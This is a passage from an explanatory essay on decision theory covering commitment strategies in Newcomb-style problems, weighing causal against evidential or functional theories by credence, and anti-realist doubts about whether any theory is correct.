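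Schwarz's teaching experience suggests that some people already think this way. Few of the one-boxers in one of his classes were evidentialists. Many agreed that their reasoning also favoured taking one box when both boxes are transparent, a case in which an EDT agent takes both. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there.

Supporters of the general commitment say that it is good by definition. But on Tuesday, the program with two predictors would prefer to commit itself only about Wednesday's boxes, because extending the commitment to Monday's would cost $1,000. If it had to commit itself about both or neither, it would choose both and expect to gain $978,000. Supporters reply that people rarely face this problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves in enough detail. That is plausible for people, but much less so for programs whose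 original code someone has kept.

A general commitment can also backfire. Schwarz describes a problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts the million in the closed box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If the demon is right 99% of the time, committed one-boxers average $11,000 and two-boxers $991,000. One-boxers therefore average $980,000 less than two-boxers, which slightly outweighs their $979,000 advantage in the original problem. Whether to commit in advance therefore depends on which of the two problems you are more likely to face.

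This demon fails Yudkowsky and Soares's test of fairness, but someone choosing a disposition for life has to consider all the problems she may meet, fair or not. A reader gave Schwarz a better answer, that people reward trustworthiness every day and hardly anyone behaves like this demon. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so everyday cooperation may not be a Newcomb problem.

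The commitment proposal also doesn't replace logical counterfactuals. If the agent faces an imperfect copy of herself, the best commitment depends on whether the copy's choice would change with hers. Supporters accept this. They are trying to explain why an agent might keep to a policy after seeing what has happened, and they leave open which counterfactuals she should use to choose that policy.

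### Giving each theory a weight

An agent who can't decide between the theories could hedge, as people do when they are unsure about the facts. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, explores the view that rational choice should take such uncertainty into account. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, describe one way to do it. The agent works out the value of an option under each theory, multiplies each value by her credence in the theory, and adds the results. They apply this mainly to CDT and EDT but say their argument covers FDT too. If c is her credence in the logical theory, the value of an act is

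V(a) = c × (logical value of a) + (1 − c) × (causal value of a)

Robert Nozick made a similar proposal in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). According to MacAskill and colleagues, he thought that both CDT and EDT have real authority, and his weights measure how much authority each has rather than how likely each is to be true.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with two cases in which the predictor is perfect. In the first, the closed box contains either a million doses of a life-saving cure or nothing, and the open box contains a stick of gum. It seems right to take only the closed box. In the second, the open box contains a million doses, and the closed box contains either another million doses and some gum, or nothing. Here it seems right to take both boxes. A CDT agent takes both boxes in each case and an EDT agent takes only the closed box, so neither theory alone explains both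 judgments. In a survey MacAskill and colleagues ran, people were also more likely to one-box when more was at stake according to EDT, though this doesn't show that stakes should affect the choice.

Another of their arguments concerns a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. The book costs $5, and lives depend on your choice of boxes. If you ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, you shouldn't buy the book, because under either theory, reading it and then choosing correctly is $5 worse than choosing correctly without it. But it seems reckless not to buy it.

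In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is $979,000 better according to the logical theory and $1,000 worse according to the causal one. The hedging agent takes one box when

979,000c > 1,000(1 − c), that is, when c > 0.00102

so a credence of about 0.1% in the logical theory is enough. Kment's hybrid gave the same threshold, but for an agent who is unsure whether the past has settled her choice. Now suppose she faces the bomb and values not burning at $10 million. The logical theory favours Left by $100, and the causal theory favours Right by $9,999,900. She takes Left only when

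100c > 9,999,900(1 − c), that is, when c > 0.99999

| Problem | At stake in the logical theory | At stake in the causal theory | Credence needed to follow the logical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $979,010 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $100 | 2% |
| Bomb | $100 | $9,999,900 | 99.999% |

Anyone whose credence in the logical theory is between 2% and 99.999% takes one box, pays the driver, pays Omega and avoids the bomb. Neither theory alone supports this combination, because an FDT agent would take Left, the box with the bomb, and a CDT agent would take both of Newcomb's boxes. A person who wants to pay the driver but avoid the bomb can defend both choices by pointing to the stakes. Some thresholds are less extreme. With the payoffs used earlier for Procreation, the son has children only if he is more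 than two-thirds confident in FDT.

### Whether the stakes are comparable

The weighted sum makes sense only if a dollar counts the same in both theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is easier to achieve for decision theories than for moral ones. Rival moral theorists value different things, but causal and evidential theorists disagree only about how to calculate the expected value of an outcome. The agent can therefore use the same values in both calculations. If her values come from an ethical theory, they are the same whichever decision theory is true. If they have to come from her preferences, a general version of Joyce's theorem can supply one set of values for both.

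This argument is less convincing for updateless theories, which also use different probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, the $4,950 is an average over heads and tails, while the $100 is what the agent loses once the coin has landed tails. Since Omega asks for money only half the time, we could also count the payers' gain as $9,900 per request, which would lower the threshold from 2% to 1%.

In Bomb the method of counting matters far more. People who would take Left save $100 almost every time and see a bomb once in a trillion trillion times. Their average gain divided by their chance of seeing a bomb is about $10²⁶ per bomb. An agent who used that figure would take Left if her credence in FDT were above 10⁻¹⁹, rather than above 99.999%. Even if both theories assign the same value to every outcome, that doesn't settle which figure she should use. So the hedging agent avoids the bomb only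 if she compares the average gain from a policy with the loss from a single act, and it isn't obvious that she should.

### Which theory does the weighing

The agent also needs a reason to follow the weighted sum. She could instead act on whichever theory she finds most probable and ignore the stakes, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. If she has 90% credence in CDT, she takes both of Newcomb's boxes under this rule but only one under the weighted sum. If she is unsure which rule is right, she needs a third theory to weigh the rules, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume it has some solution.

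They also find it hard to say in what sense she "ought" to hedge. In ethics, one can say that a person morally ought to follow the true moral theory but rationally ought to hedge when she doesn't know which it is. Here the theories she is unsure about are already theories of what she rationally ought to do.

### Small credences and enormous stakes

Larger prizes can lower the threshold below 0.1%. If Newcomb's closed box might contain $1 billion, an agent who gave the logical theory just over a one-in-a-million chance of being right would still take only that box.

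MacAskill and colleagues endorse a result of this kind. In their main example, the open box contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and the closed box contains ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing is better by 8.8 lives according to EDT and worse by one life according to CDT. If the agent's credence in EDT is 1%, she should take both boxes.

But suppose she cares about everyone, and many other people who reason somewhat as she does will face similar choices. Under EDT, her one-boxing is evidence that they will one-box too, so the lives they save also count in favor of one-boxing. Under CDT, they make no difference because she can't influence them. If her choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by only one percentage point, 1,025 such people are enough to change the answer. MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be far more in the future.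 They conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she is much more confident in CDT. If the universe contains infinitely many people like her, then on one way of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero is enough.

MacAskill and colleagues deny that the scale of value they apply to both theories is biased towards EDT. In one of their examples, an altruist gives her winnings to charity, while her evil twin faces the same problem for half the money and spends his winnings undoing her work. This halves the stakes for EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, but leaves them at $10,000 for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare. If so, an altruist who is 99% confident in CDT will still follow EDT in nearly every case where the two conflict, even though she weighed the theories to take both into account.

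### Whether there is anything to be uncertain about

The agent can assign a credence to each theory only if one of them could be correct. Some participants doubt that argument could ever show which one is correct. Soares regards the two theories as internally consistent but contradictory to each other, and Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, calls the debate over the one-boxers' wealth a standoff.

Lewis found that an evidentialist can consistently deny that a predictor could make irrational people rich. He had hoped to show that everyone must admit this, whatever they think rationality is, because then the one-boxers' money would not show that one-boxing is rational. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave a million dollars for anyone he predicts will make the choice that is irrational by evidential standards. If that choice were two-boxing, two-boxing would be evidence of a million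 dollars, and so would be rational by those standards after all. The same is true of one-boxing. If neither choice were irrational, he would leave nothing, and declining the thousand would then be irrational. So no such predictor is possible, at least for an agent who hasn't yet made up her mind. By causal standards, Newcomb's original predictor does make irrational people rich. Each side can therefore explain the winnings in its own terms.

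Lewis still believed two-boxing was rational. An anti-realist would go further and deny that there is any fact about which choice is rational. We can say what each act would cause, and perhaps what would happen if the agent's decision function returned something else. On this view, there is nothing more to discover, and the two sides merely use the word "rational" differently.

If the anti-realist is right, there is no fact for the book from the year 10,000 to prove or for the agent's credence c to be about. Nozick's weights might still make sense, because they don't measure the probability that a theory is true. An agent could give some weight to what her act causes and some to what follows from her way of reasoning, much as a person might care about both honesty and kindness. But nothing would make one set of weights correct. If one agent gave the logical theory a weight of 1% and another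 gave it 0.01%, they would choose differently in Newcomb's problem, and neither would be mistaken.

Anti-realists also have to explain what is wrong with always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. If no fact favours causal or logical counterfactuals, no fact seems to count against the alphabetical rule either. They can reply that nobody cares about alphabetical order, while many people care about the effects of their acts and about what would happen if everyone who reasons as they do chose differently. This reply gives people who care about both a reason to use both counterfactuals, but gives none to someone who cares only about the effects of her own act.
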